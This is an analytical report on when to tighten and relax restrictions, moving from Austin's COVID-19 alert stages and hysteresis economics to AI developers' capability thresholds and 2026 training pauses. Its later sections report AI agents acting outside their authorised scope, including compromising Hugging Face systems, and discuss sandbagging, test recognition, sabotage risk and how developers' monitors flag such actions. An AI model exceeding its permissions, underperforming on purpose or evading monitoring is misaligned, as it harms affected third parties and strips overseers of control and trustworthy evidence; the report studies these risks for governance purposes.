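The comparison somewhat favours the optimised rule, because the same model chose that rule's lines and scored all the rules. The city's experience was a harder test. In October 2020, hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity from 331 patients to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. Yang and colleagues recalculated and found that the orange and red stages should start earlier. The city accepted this but, for fear of undermining public trust, waited until admissions began to rise before announcing it.

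Austin went to red on 23 December. The number of patients in intensive care peaked just below 200 on 12 January 2021, so the trigger worked, but with almost no margin. The city relaxed to orange on 9 February and to yellow on 13 March. Red lasted 48 days, compared with a forecast median of 14 and an upper estimate of 16, but the forecast assumed the larger capacity and the older lines.

By late March, Austin's county had reported 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 statewide. The area also spent fewer days that winter under state-ordered limits on surgery and businesses than any of the state's other 21 hospital regions. These results are encouraging, but they come from the people who designed the system. Cities also differ in age, wealth and willingness to wear masks, and nobody has separated the effects of those differences from the effect of the alerts.

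### Why a single line makes restrictions flicker

Austin's two-week minimum addressed a problem that affects any trigger based on a noisy indicator. Suppose a regulator reads a danger index once a week and restricts an activity whenever the reading is above 50. The true level is 48, so the activity should be unrestricted. But each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 5, independent from week to week.

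About 34% of readings will then be above 50. The restriction starts or ends whenever two consecutive weekly readings fall on opposite sides of the line, which happens with probability 2 × 0.34 × 0.66, or 45%, each week. That is about 23 switches a year, and the average restriction lasts a week and a half.

Hysteresis prevents most of this. Suppose the regulator tightens above 55 and relaxes only below 40. About 8.1% of readings are above 55 and 5.5% are below 40, so the average restriction lasts 1/0.055, or about 18 weeks, and the average unrestricted period lasts 1/0.081, or about 12 weeks. Switches fall to about 3 a year. But the activity is now restricted 60% of the time, although its true level hasn't changed.

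The table adds three other rules and a second case, in which the true level is 52 and the restriction is warranted.

| Rule | Switches a year (true level 48) | Time restricted when harmless (48) | Time restricted when dangerous (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line at 50 | 23 | 34% | 66% |
| One line at 50, at least two weeks in each state | 16 | 39% | 61% |
| Tighten at 55, relax at 45 | 6 | 23% | 77% |
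| Tighten at 55, relax at 40 | 3 | 60% | 97% |
| One line at 50, using a four-week average read every four weeks | 4 | 21% | 79% |

A gap from 45 to 55, centred on the original line, reduces both kinds of error as well as switching, because leaving the current state takes a stronger reading and strong readings are more reliable. Averaging does slightly better because it uses all the data, but the regulator may then learn of a sudden rise up to four weeks late.

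Lowering the relaxing line from 45 to 40 adds 20 percentage points of protection when the activity is dangerous and 37 points of restriction when it is harmless. If the two cases are equally common, and leaving aside the burden of switching, the lower line is worthwhile when a dangerous week without restrictions is at least about twice as bad as a harmless week with them. If the harmless case is 19 times as common, the ratio has to be at least about 35. Setting a low relaxing line, like setting a low tightening line, is therefore a judgment about how bad each error is. A regulator who wants only to stop the flicker between stages can do so with a narrower gap between the two lines.

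### How switching costs set the width of the gap

Economists have derived such gaps from the cost of changing course. Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) considers a firm that must pay to enter a market and again to leave it, while the price of its product changes unpredictably. Suppose a plant makes one unit a year at a running cost of $100, and costs $400 to open and $40 to close. At 5% interest, opening costs $20 a year and closing costs $2. By simple accounting, the owner would open the plant at a price of $120 and close it at $98.

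Dixit showed that the owner should wait for a price above $120 to open and a price below $98 to close. The price may soon reverse, and waiting avoids paying for a mistaken move. In the band of inaction between the two trigger prices, an open plant stays open and a closed one stays closed, so a temporary price rise can have a lasting effect. In *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992), Dixit used this to explain why firms often run at a loss for long periods before they close.

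An escalation trigger has similar costs. Imposing a restriction interrupts work, and lifting it means restarting that work and perhaps having to stop it again. If each switch costs k and the gap has width w, a wider gap means fewer switches, at a total cost roughly proportional to k/w. But a wider gap also leaves the restriction in the wrong state for longer, and when the index is further from the right line, so this cost grows roughly as w². With the constants left out, the regulator wants the smallest value of

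k/w + w²,

which occurs where w³ = k/2. The best width therefore grows with the cube root of the switching cost. *Transaction Costs, Trading Volume, and the Liquidity Premium* (2011) uses the same sum to explain how far an investor should let a portfolio drift before trading.

Because the best gap grows with the cube root of the switching cost, multiplying that cost by eight only doubles the gap, and a cost one-thousandth as large still justifies a gap a tenth as wide. This fits the conclusion of *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1991) that hysteresis matters even when a decision is only slightly costly to reverse. The exact power depends on the problem. In *Asymptotics for Fixed Transaction Costs* (2013), where an investor pays a flat fee per trade, similar reasoning gives a fourth root, so the fee must rise sixteenfold to double the gap.

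Noise is a less dependable guide to the width. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, which extends the theory to many kinds of random process, finds that more volatility can widen or narrow the band, depending on the process. The amount of data the regulator has matters too. According to *Switching Cost Models as Hypothesis Tests* (2018), someone estimating an unknown quantity from accumulating data should use a band that shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, as a confidence interval does, so four times as much data halves the width. A regulator might therefore start with a wide band for a new technology and narrow it as data accumulate.

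Under the theory, switching costs lower the line for relaxing but also raise the line for tightening, which is awkward for safety. *Real Option AI* (2025) derives this result for a company that must pay a fixed cost to patch an AI model it has released. The higher the cost, the more misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) the company tolerates before it acts.

That may be sensible for a firm weighing its own recoverable losses. When a miss could do irreversible harm to other people, a delay in tightening is much worse than an unnecessary pause, and the sum above leaves out that delay. The regulator does better to set the tightening line from the cost ratio and put most of the gap below it. Making pauses less disruptive also helps, for instance by designing projects to stop and restart without losing much work.

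### A lower line, a minimum period or fresh proof

A lower line for relaxing works well when the indicator is noisy but unaffected by the restriction. A lower line would not have helped with the countercyclical capital buffer, because the credit gap kept rising after the crisis began.

A minimum period is simpler to explain and gives people time to adjust. It should last at least as long as the restriction takes to show its effect. In Austin, the number of patients in intensive care kept rising for 20 days after the city moved to red, so a regulator watching that number would have learned little in the first two weeks. But a minimum period also prolongs obvious false alarms. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, admissions sometimes crossed the red line only briefly, yet the city had to stay at red for the full two weeks before it could return to orange.

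Fresh proof means showing that the danger has gone or is under control. The rule for setting the threshold can also be used to calculate how much proof is enough. Suppose an alarm has raised the probability of danger to 10%, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the action threshold just under 1%. The odds of danger then have to fall from 1:9 to 1:100, which requires evidence about 11 times as likely to come from a harmless case as from a dangerous one.

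Quiet readings can supply this evidence if they are informative. In the weekly index, a reading of 48 is about 1.4 times as likely when the true level is 48 as when it is 52. One or two such readings would not be enough to lift the restriction, but eight in a row would be, because their ratios multiply to about 13.

But this calculation fails if the restriction holds the index down. If the index would also read 48 for a dangerous activity under restriction, a quiet week is equally likely whether the activity is dangerous or safe. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, and no number of quiet weeks can justify relaxing. Austin's stages held down admissions in this way. Yang and colleagues estimated that, if nobody were immune, each infected person would infect about 1.02 others in the red stage and 2.29 in the blue one. Low admissions in the red stage showed that the lockdown was working, but were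 weak evidence of what would happen without it.

Austin could relax anyway, as long as it had enough free beds to survive another rise, because it could tighten again if admissions climbed. An AI developer that withdraws a model after a serious incident will also see incidents stop, but it can't count on absorbing another one if the next could be catastrophic. Before it restores the model, it needs evidence other than the lack of incidents, such as tests showing that the model no longer behaves dangerously under the conditions that caused the incident. The US capital rules require something similar of the weakest banks.

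### When to relax slowly and when to relax quickly

Slow relaxation suits dangers that can return quickly and do lasting harm, especially if they are hard to detect while the restriction is in place. Relaxing one stage at a time also provides information, as Austin's step from red to orange did. Low admissions in orange are better evidence about whether yellow is safe than low admissions in red. The method works only if the first signs of a relapse are mild enough to survive.

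There is a good case for relaxing quickly when the restriction is expensive and the cause of the alarm is known and fixed. A company that stopped training an AI model because of a faulty barrier around its test environment could restart once it had repaired the barrier and outside testers had failed to get through. Waiting another three months would add little evidence. The case is much weaker if the alarm suggested there might be other faults and the company has fixed only the one it found.

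Pandemic alert levels have sometimes fallen too early or kept rising for too long. *WHO Global Situational Alert System* evaluates a World Health Organization scheme that rated countries by the seriousness of their COVID-19 outbreaks. The scheme usually raised the alert level before hospital numbers peaked. But in Cyprus and Finland, the level fell during the first peak while hospital numbers were still rising, possibly because those countries' capacity had changed. In Belgium in late 2021, the level kept rising after admissions to intensive care had started to fall.

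### Restrictions that nobody lifts

An alert can also stay up because nobody has a reason to lower it. In March 2002, after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a colour-coded terrorism alert with five levels, from green to red. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle level, in the scheme's nine years. The level for air travel rose to orange in August 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners, and stayed there until the government abolished the scheme in 2011.

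The threat may have justified some of this, but officials' incentives would have led to much the same result without it. An official who lowered the alert just before an attack would take the blame, while the burden of leaving it up was spread over millions of travellers. The absence of attacks didn't show whether the alert was still needed, because it could mean that the threat had passed or that the precautions were working. An alert that never changes carries no information, so the public had little reason to respond to it.

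The scheme that replaced it gave each alert an end date, which officials could extend if the threat continued. An end date reverses the default, so an alert lapses unless officials decide to keep it. This is a good remedy where false alarms are the main worry, but it is riskier where a miss could be irreversible, because a distracted or divided authority could let a necessary restriction expire.

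In such cases, it is safer to set a deadline for a decision than for the restriction to end. The restriction stays in force, but by a fixed date the authority must publish its current estimate of the danger, the losses the restriction is causing and the evidence that would be enough to end it. Ideally, it would name that evidence when it imposes the restriction, before anyone knows the test results. If the authority demands proof of safety without saying what would count as proof, the restriction can last as long as the yellow alert did.

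## Capability thresholds at AI developers: acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Rising hospital admissions gave Austin's officials time to close restaurants. An AI developer may get no such warning, because a model that could help someone build a weapon does no visible harm until somebody uses it. The largest developers therefore base their safeguards on what a model can do in tests. Each has published a framework of capability thresholds, and laws in California and the European Union increasingly require one.

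### From a test result to a safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds:

- A model can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
- A model can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- An AI system has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors.
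- AI systems can automate research, or speed it up dramatically.

For known weapons, Anthropic responds with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include automatic filters that screen conversations for dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels in each area of risk. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels and an earlier alert threshold on its tests, to give the company time to prepare.

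The differences are clearest for cyber-attacks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the three companies' wording, summarised here:

| Developer and level | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold for cyber-attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI, High | Automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and use of valuable software flaws |
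| OpenAI, Critical | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a broad goal alone |

### Quick tests before slow ones

A full evaluation can take weeks of specialists' time, so developers use quicker checks to decide when to run one. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements made after the main training run had accumulated. Anthropic had lengthened this interval from three months after finding that the shorter one pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of quality.

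The same revision turned a threshold for autonomous ability into a checkpoint. Previously, reaching it would have triggered the stricter safeguards automatically. After the revision, reaching it led to more tests and faster work on safeguards. OpenAI similarly separates automated evaluations from "deep dives" by experts.

Screening models with a quick test reduces the number of full evaluations, but a dangerous model that passes the quick test never gets a full one. Suppose the quick test flags 98% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones, the full evaluation flags 90% and 10%, and their errors are independent. For 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous, the developer runs 412 full evaluations, stops 39 harmless models and misses 2.4 dangerous ones on average. Giving every model the full evaluation would stop 98 harmless models and miss 2 dangerous ones. The quick test is therefore worth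 using if missing a dangerous model is up to about 160 times as bad as stopping a harmless one, even before counting the evaluations it saves.

Karnofsky (2024) argues in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that for a quick test to be safe to rely on, it should be much easier than the dangerous task, so that a model that fails the test would almost certainly fail the task. He proposes pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest test a developer could in principle run. In one example, a model guides an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction.

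Once a model passes an easy test of a dangerous capability, the developer can no longer cite failure on that test as evidence that the model is safe. The pass doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because the real task is harder. Unless a harder test is ready, the developer has to decide what to do without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

The earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep ASL-2 safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic would run a follow-up assessment to check that it didn't need stronger ones. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, as it had for earlier models, though it had not concluded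 that the model had crossed it.

OpenAI made two similar decisions. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

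Escalating on this little evidence is easier to justify when the safeguards cost less. At a cost ratio of 100, the action threshold for a pause is about 1%. A filter that blocks a narrow set of biology questions might cost a tenth as much as a pause. If it prevented as much harm, its cost ratio would be 1,000 and its action threshold about 0.1%.

No one has shown any of these three decisions to be right or wrong. Later models were more capable, so the developers had no reason to establish whether Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent had been dangerous. A developer that always acts when it cannot rule out danger may never learn its false-alarm rate.

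The GPT-6 Astra case is more informative. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had a Critical level of cyber ability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it rated the model Critical. Two days later it began a limited release, with the full cyber abilities available only to a small group of testers. If OpenAI had waited for the rating, it would have acted 25 days later. The delay could have mattered, because the framework requires safeguards at the Critical level even while a model is in development.

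A rule-out standard becomes harder to apply as models approach a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was a sensible compromise, because the report was much less burdensome than the full safeguards and Anthropic would write it whether or not it judged that the model had crossed the threshold.

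### A trial that neither proves nor excludes danger

The best public experiment on AI and laboratory work shows how much the decision to act depends on the standard of evidence. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. The novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

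These percentages represent 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could not have detected even a large effect. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the AI could have cut the completion rate by four-fifths or nearly tripled it.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the separate tasks, which more people completed. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

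A developer that waits for proof of danger would find none here, because the interval includes 1, the value for no effect. A developer that must rule danger out would decide how large an effect is dangerous and check whether the interval excludes it. The table is based on a bell curve for the estimate on a logarithmic scale, which closely matches the published interval.

| Increase in success that counts as dangerous | Probability that the true effect is larger | Escalate on proof (above 95%)? | Escalate unless ruled out (above 1%)? |
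|---|---|---|---|
| Any increase | 85% | no | yes |
| Twofold | 13% | no | yes |
| Threefold | 0.9% | no | no, but only just |
| Fivefold | under 0.01% | no | no |

Requiring proof of danger leads to the same result in every row, while the result under the rule-out standard depends on where the threshold is set. A developer that adopts the rule-out standard without specifying the size of effect it fears has not yet made the main decision.

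Ruling out danger can also require much more data. If the estimated effect remained 1.4-fold, a trial would need about 660 participants, more than four times as many, to reduce the probability of a twofold effect to 1%. Even then, it would cover only novices, a few tasks and one year's models. A 1.4-fold increase in success in the lab also need not mean a 1.4-fold increase in attacks, because an attacker must also obtain materials and spread the agent.

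### Why capability tests lean towards misses

Test results give a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails at a task might succeed with different testers or methods, so its true ability may be well above what the tests showed.

One reason is that testers may fail to elicit the model's best performance. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A test that allows only one attempt understates the danger, because a malicious user can keep trying. If attempts are independent, a model that solves a problem on 10% of them will solve it at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. Anthropic judged that the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low.

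Models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave differently because they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says its evidence is limited partly because models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Better testing makes ordinary elicitation failures rarer, but sandbagging and test recognition could become worse problems as models improve.

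Tests can also overstate danger. Leaked questions can inflate scores, and a written exam leaves out the practical difficulties of laboratory work. An easy test therefore tends to raise false alarms about the real task, even though it gives only a lower bound on the skill it measures. Developers need to know which error is larger before they move a threshold to correct for it.

### How often a crossing goes unnoticed

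*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of tests that can miss danger but never raise false alarms. The model rates danger from 0 to 10, and each test targets a particular level. A test can detect danger only if the AI system has reached that level. The developer's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected.

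The quality of testing at level u is a detection rate, r(u), which is higher where the developer has more or better tests. Suppose a system's true level is y, above the danger threshold y\*. The developer overlooks the crossing only if every test between y\* and y fails to detect it, and the probability of this is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to y.

With a constant rate, the integral is the rate multiplied by the distance past the threshold. If the threshold is 5, the system has reached 10 and the rate is 0.5, the integral is 2.5 and the chance of a miss is e^−2.5, or 8%. If the system has reached 6, the chance of a miss is 61%, because few tests have had a chance to catch it.

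Bova and colleagues then consider sparser testing above level 6, as might happen if nobody had the resources to design harder tests, with the rate there dropping to 0.1. The table shows their scenarios for a system at level 10, calculated using detection rates that reproduce their reported results. The last column uses Bayes' rule to give the updated probability of danger for a developer who put it at 10% before testing and then found nothing.

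| Danger threshold and testing | Chance of missing the crossing | Probability of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 5, rate 2 throughout | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Threshold 5, rate 0.5 throughout | 8% | 0.9% |
| Threshold 5, rate 2, dropping to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 1.0% |
| Threshold 5, rate 0.5, dropping to 0.1 above level 6 | 41% | 4.3% |
| Threshold 8, rate 0.1 above level 6 | 82% | 8.3% |

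At a cost ratio of 100, a clean result justifies standing down only if it brings the probability of danger below about 1%. Moderate testing throughout the scale barely meets this limit. The same testing with a gap at the top leaves the probability at more than four times the limit, and if the danger threshold lies inside the gap, a clean result is almost worthless. Developers therefore need tests for levels both below and above the threshold. If they test only the highest levels, they lose track of the system's progress and learn too late that it has crossed the threshold.

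The model can also be used to estimate how much margin to leave. If the detection rate r is constant, the estimate settles about 1/r levels below the true level, which is two levels when r is 0.5. A developer that wants to act at level 5 should then act when its tests show level 3. Anthropic's first policy included such a margin, a buffer of six times the computing power between the models it tested and the threshold. The company dropped the fixed figure in 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. That is a fair objection to the number six, but uncertainty about the size of the error is a reason for a wider margin.

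Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, so the percentages are not estimates for any real developer. Because they assume no false alarms, their model alone can't determine the best threshold. The model does include the possibility that staff under a tight deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then design new tests to justify the dismissal, an error that better tests would not remove.

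### Thresholds that do not line up

A dangerous model can also go unflagged because companies disagree about where the threshold is. Anterola and colleagues find that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber-attacks describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI judges a model by what it can do, and Google DeepMind by how much harm it would add, so the same model could reach OpenAI's High level and still fall below Google DeepMind's threshold. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level. In 2025, Anthropic said that cyber abilities could pose serious risks but that the right threshold was unclear. It dropped the category from its 2026 policy without settling the question, though it still tests for these abilities.

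Anterola and colleagues propose converting the different wordings into expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage per success, both with and without AI, and take the difference. In an invented example, criminals without AI make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed in 1% and do $10 million of damage each time, for an expected $100 million a year. If AI raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2%, the total becomes $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. If limiting access to vetted users cuts the added harm by nine-tenths, it falls to $20 million.

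Unlike a list of abilities, this method makes the effect of restricted access explicit, but it needs numbers that hardly anyone has. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). A model that raised that cost by 1% would add $1 billion to $10 billion a year. For biology, they conclude that the evidence is too weak to support any shared estimate.

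For automated AI research, they replace expected harm with a test for a break in the trend. A developer would measure AI progress, establish the usual rate, and check whether a new model departs from it. They argue that this test would cover all three companies' wording. The test's weak point is probably the baseline. Regulators had the same difficulty with the credit gap, where a lasting change in the trend looked like a temporary boom until later data arrived.

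Other reviews found the frameworks vague. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which 9 of 12 companies' policies had capability thresholds and 8 had conditions for halting development. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling and colleagues graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate or specified which abilities would make them pause development.

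Vague wording in OpenAI's framework caused a public dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at the High level in cybersecurity. These safeguards were meant to guard against the model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue long projects unaided. By OpenAI's indirect measures, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

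The watchdog read this as a one-strike rule, while OpenAI read it as a composite rule requiring both signs. There is a reasonable case for the composite, since a model that can't sustain a plan is less likely to mount an attack of its own. But a rule that requires both signs is only as cautious as the less cautious of its two tests. OpenAI assumed high cyber ability because it could not rule it out. For the whole rule to meet a rule-out standard, OpenAI would have had to treat autonomy the same way. If the chance of high cyber ability were 60%, and the chance of autonomy given that ability were 10%, the chance of both would be 6%, still well above a 1% action threshold.

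### Why Anthropic made its pause pledge conditional

In its earlier policies, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, ended that unconditional promise. The company now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

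Its reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anterola and colleagues note that the other two frameworks contain related ideas. In its framework, Google DeepMind warns that its measures protect society only if other companies do something similar, while OpenAI considers how much risk its model adds to what already exists.

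The argument has some force, because a pause is worth only the harm it prevents. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but pausing prevents only a tenth of the harm because competitors would soon release equally dangerous models. The effective cost ratio is then 10, and the action threshold rises from about 1% to about 9%.

But if every developer reasons this way, each can treat the others as a reason to continue, and none of them stops. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, which describes Anthropic's new policy as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when safety cannot be assured. Anthropic says it still might pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, but this leaves pausing to its discretion and does not set a trigger.

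Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research, in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can contain the risk and its own safeguards are weaker.

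The burden of proof has therefore moved. Uncertainty about a model's danger led to stronger safeguards under the old policy, whereas under the new one no promise to delay applies when Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to resolve that uncertainty. Independent evaluators with access to several companies could reduce it, so they are important to whether the conditional promises ever take effect.

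### A threshold met by expectation

The threshold for automated AI research was soon tested. A developer can cross it by having models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. It can also cross it by observing or expecting AI progress at twice the rate it would have had without significant help from AI, or two years of progress in one. For this second condition, automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, the doubled rate is 81-fold, because yearly gains multiply.

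In its August 2026 report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. It then gave METR access to internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

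METR's estimate for October was similar. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Because the interval includes two, the estimate neither establishes a doubling nor rules one out. Under a standard that requires action until a doubling can be ruled out, Anthropic should already have been acting.

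On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, as quoted by Zinner, Anthropic based this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on current models. A document published the day before said that the newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself.

Acting on a forecast is a good way to deal with late indicators. Test scores show that research has sped up only after it has happened, much as a bank's capital falls only after its loans have gone bad. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development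 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

When Anthropic met the threshold, its policy called for ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and reports open to outside review, but did not commit the company to stopping. Its promise to delay depends on whether it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and a clear lead. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications.

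## Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: what stopped work and what let it restart

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026, usually because AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's framework set out when to add safeguards but gave little guidance on when to resume work after a halt, so the company largely worked out the conditions for restarting as it went along.

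| What OpenAI stopped | Why | How long | Ground for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a long-running model | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed | Length not given; over several weeks before 20 July | New safeguards caught many more unwanted actions in a replay |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face incident in July and early evidence of Astra's cyber ability | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
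| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same | Until 28 August | Smaller runs to check behaviour and safeguards |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An incident on 20 September | 11 days, to 1 October | Attacks on its own defences, followed by repairs |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not yet meet OpenAI's safety standards | Planned for October; still held back in November | Meeting those standards |

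### How the stops at OpenAI began and ended

The long-running model was a general-purpose system designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI let some employees use it under monitoring, then withdrew it when it took actions that the company's tests had not revealed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, employees had regained limited access several weeks earlier.

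In the same month, agents in an OpenAI evaluation acted outside their authorised scope and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. RL is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the incident and to early signs that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber-attacks.

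Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest runs were on hold. OpenAI started the largest run on 28 August, three weeks after it separately paused some internal Astra work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published four days later, reports that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it tested protections against misuse and unauthorised actions.

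On 20 September, a research model again acted outside its authorised scope while in training. This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating all its most capable models. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades made after July had been insufficient. Reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

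OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI has since published safety reports on a later model, GPT-6.2. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, they cover tests of whether agents bypass explicit denials or exceed their permissions.

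### Anthropic's narrower pauses

Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of its models on 23 July, a week before it disclosed that its agents had acted outside their authorised scope in cybersecurity tests. On 31 August it reported that it had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

The company also delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for new advanced models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The delay is therefore hard to count as an escalation.

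A narrow pause, like a capital buffer that covers only home loans, is easier to justify on weak evidence, but the developer may misjudge where the danger is. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its advanced models and on its main RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor all of the other runs in which models used tools, and the Hugging Face incident happened during an evaluation. OpenAI's September stop was much broader, although it followed an incident in a single training run. After two incidents in about ten weeks, the company had good reason to doubt that it could tell which of its other runs were safe.

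### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

OpenAI's August changes included an alert rule that requires staff to stop when they are unsure. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated reviewers, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting concerning activity.

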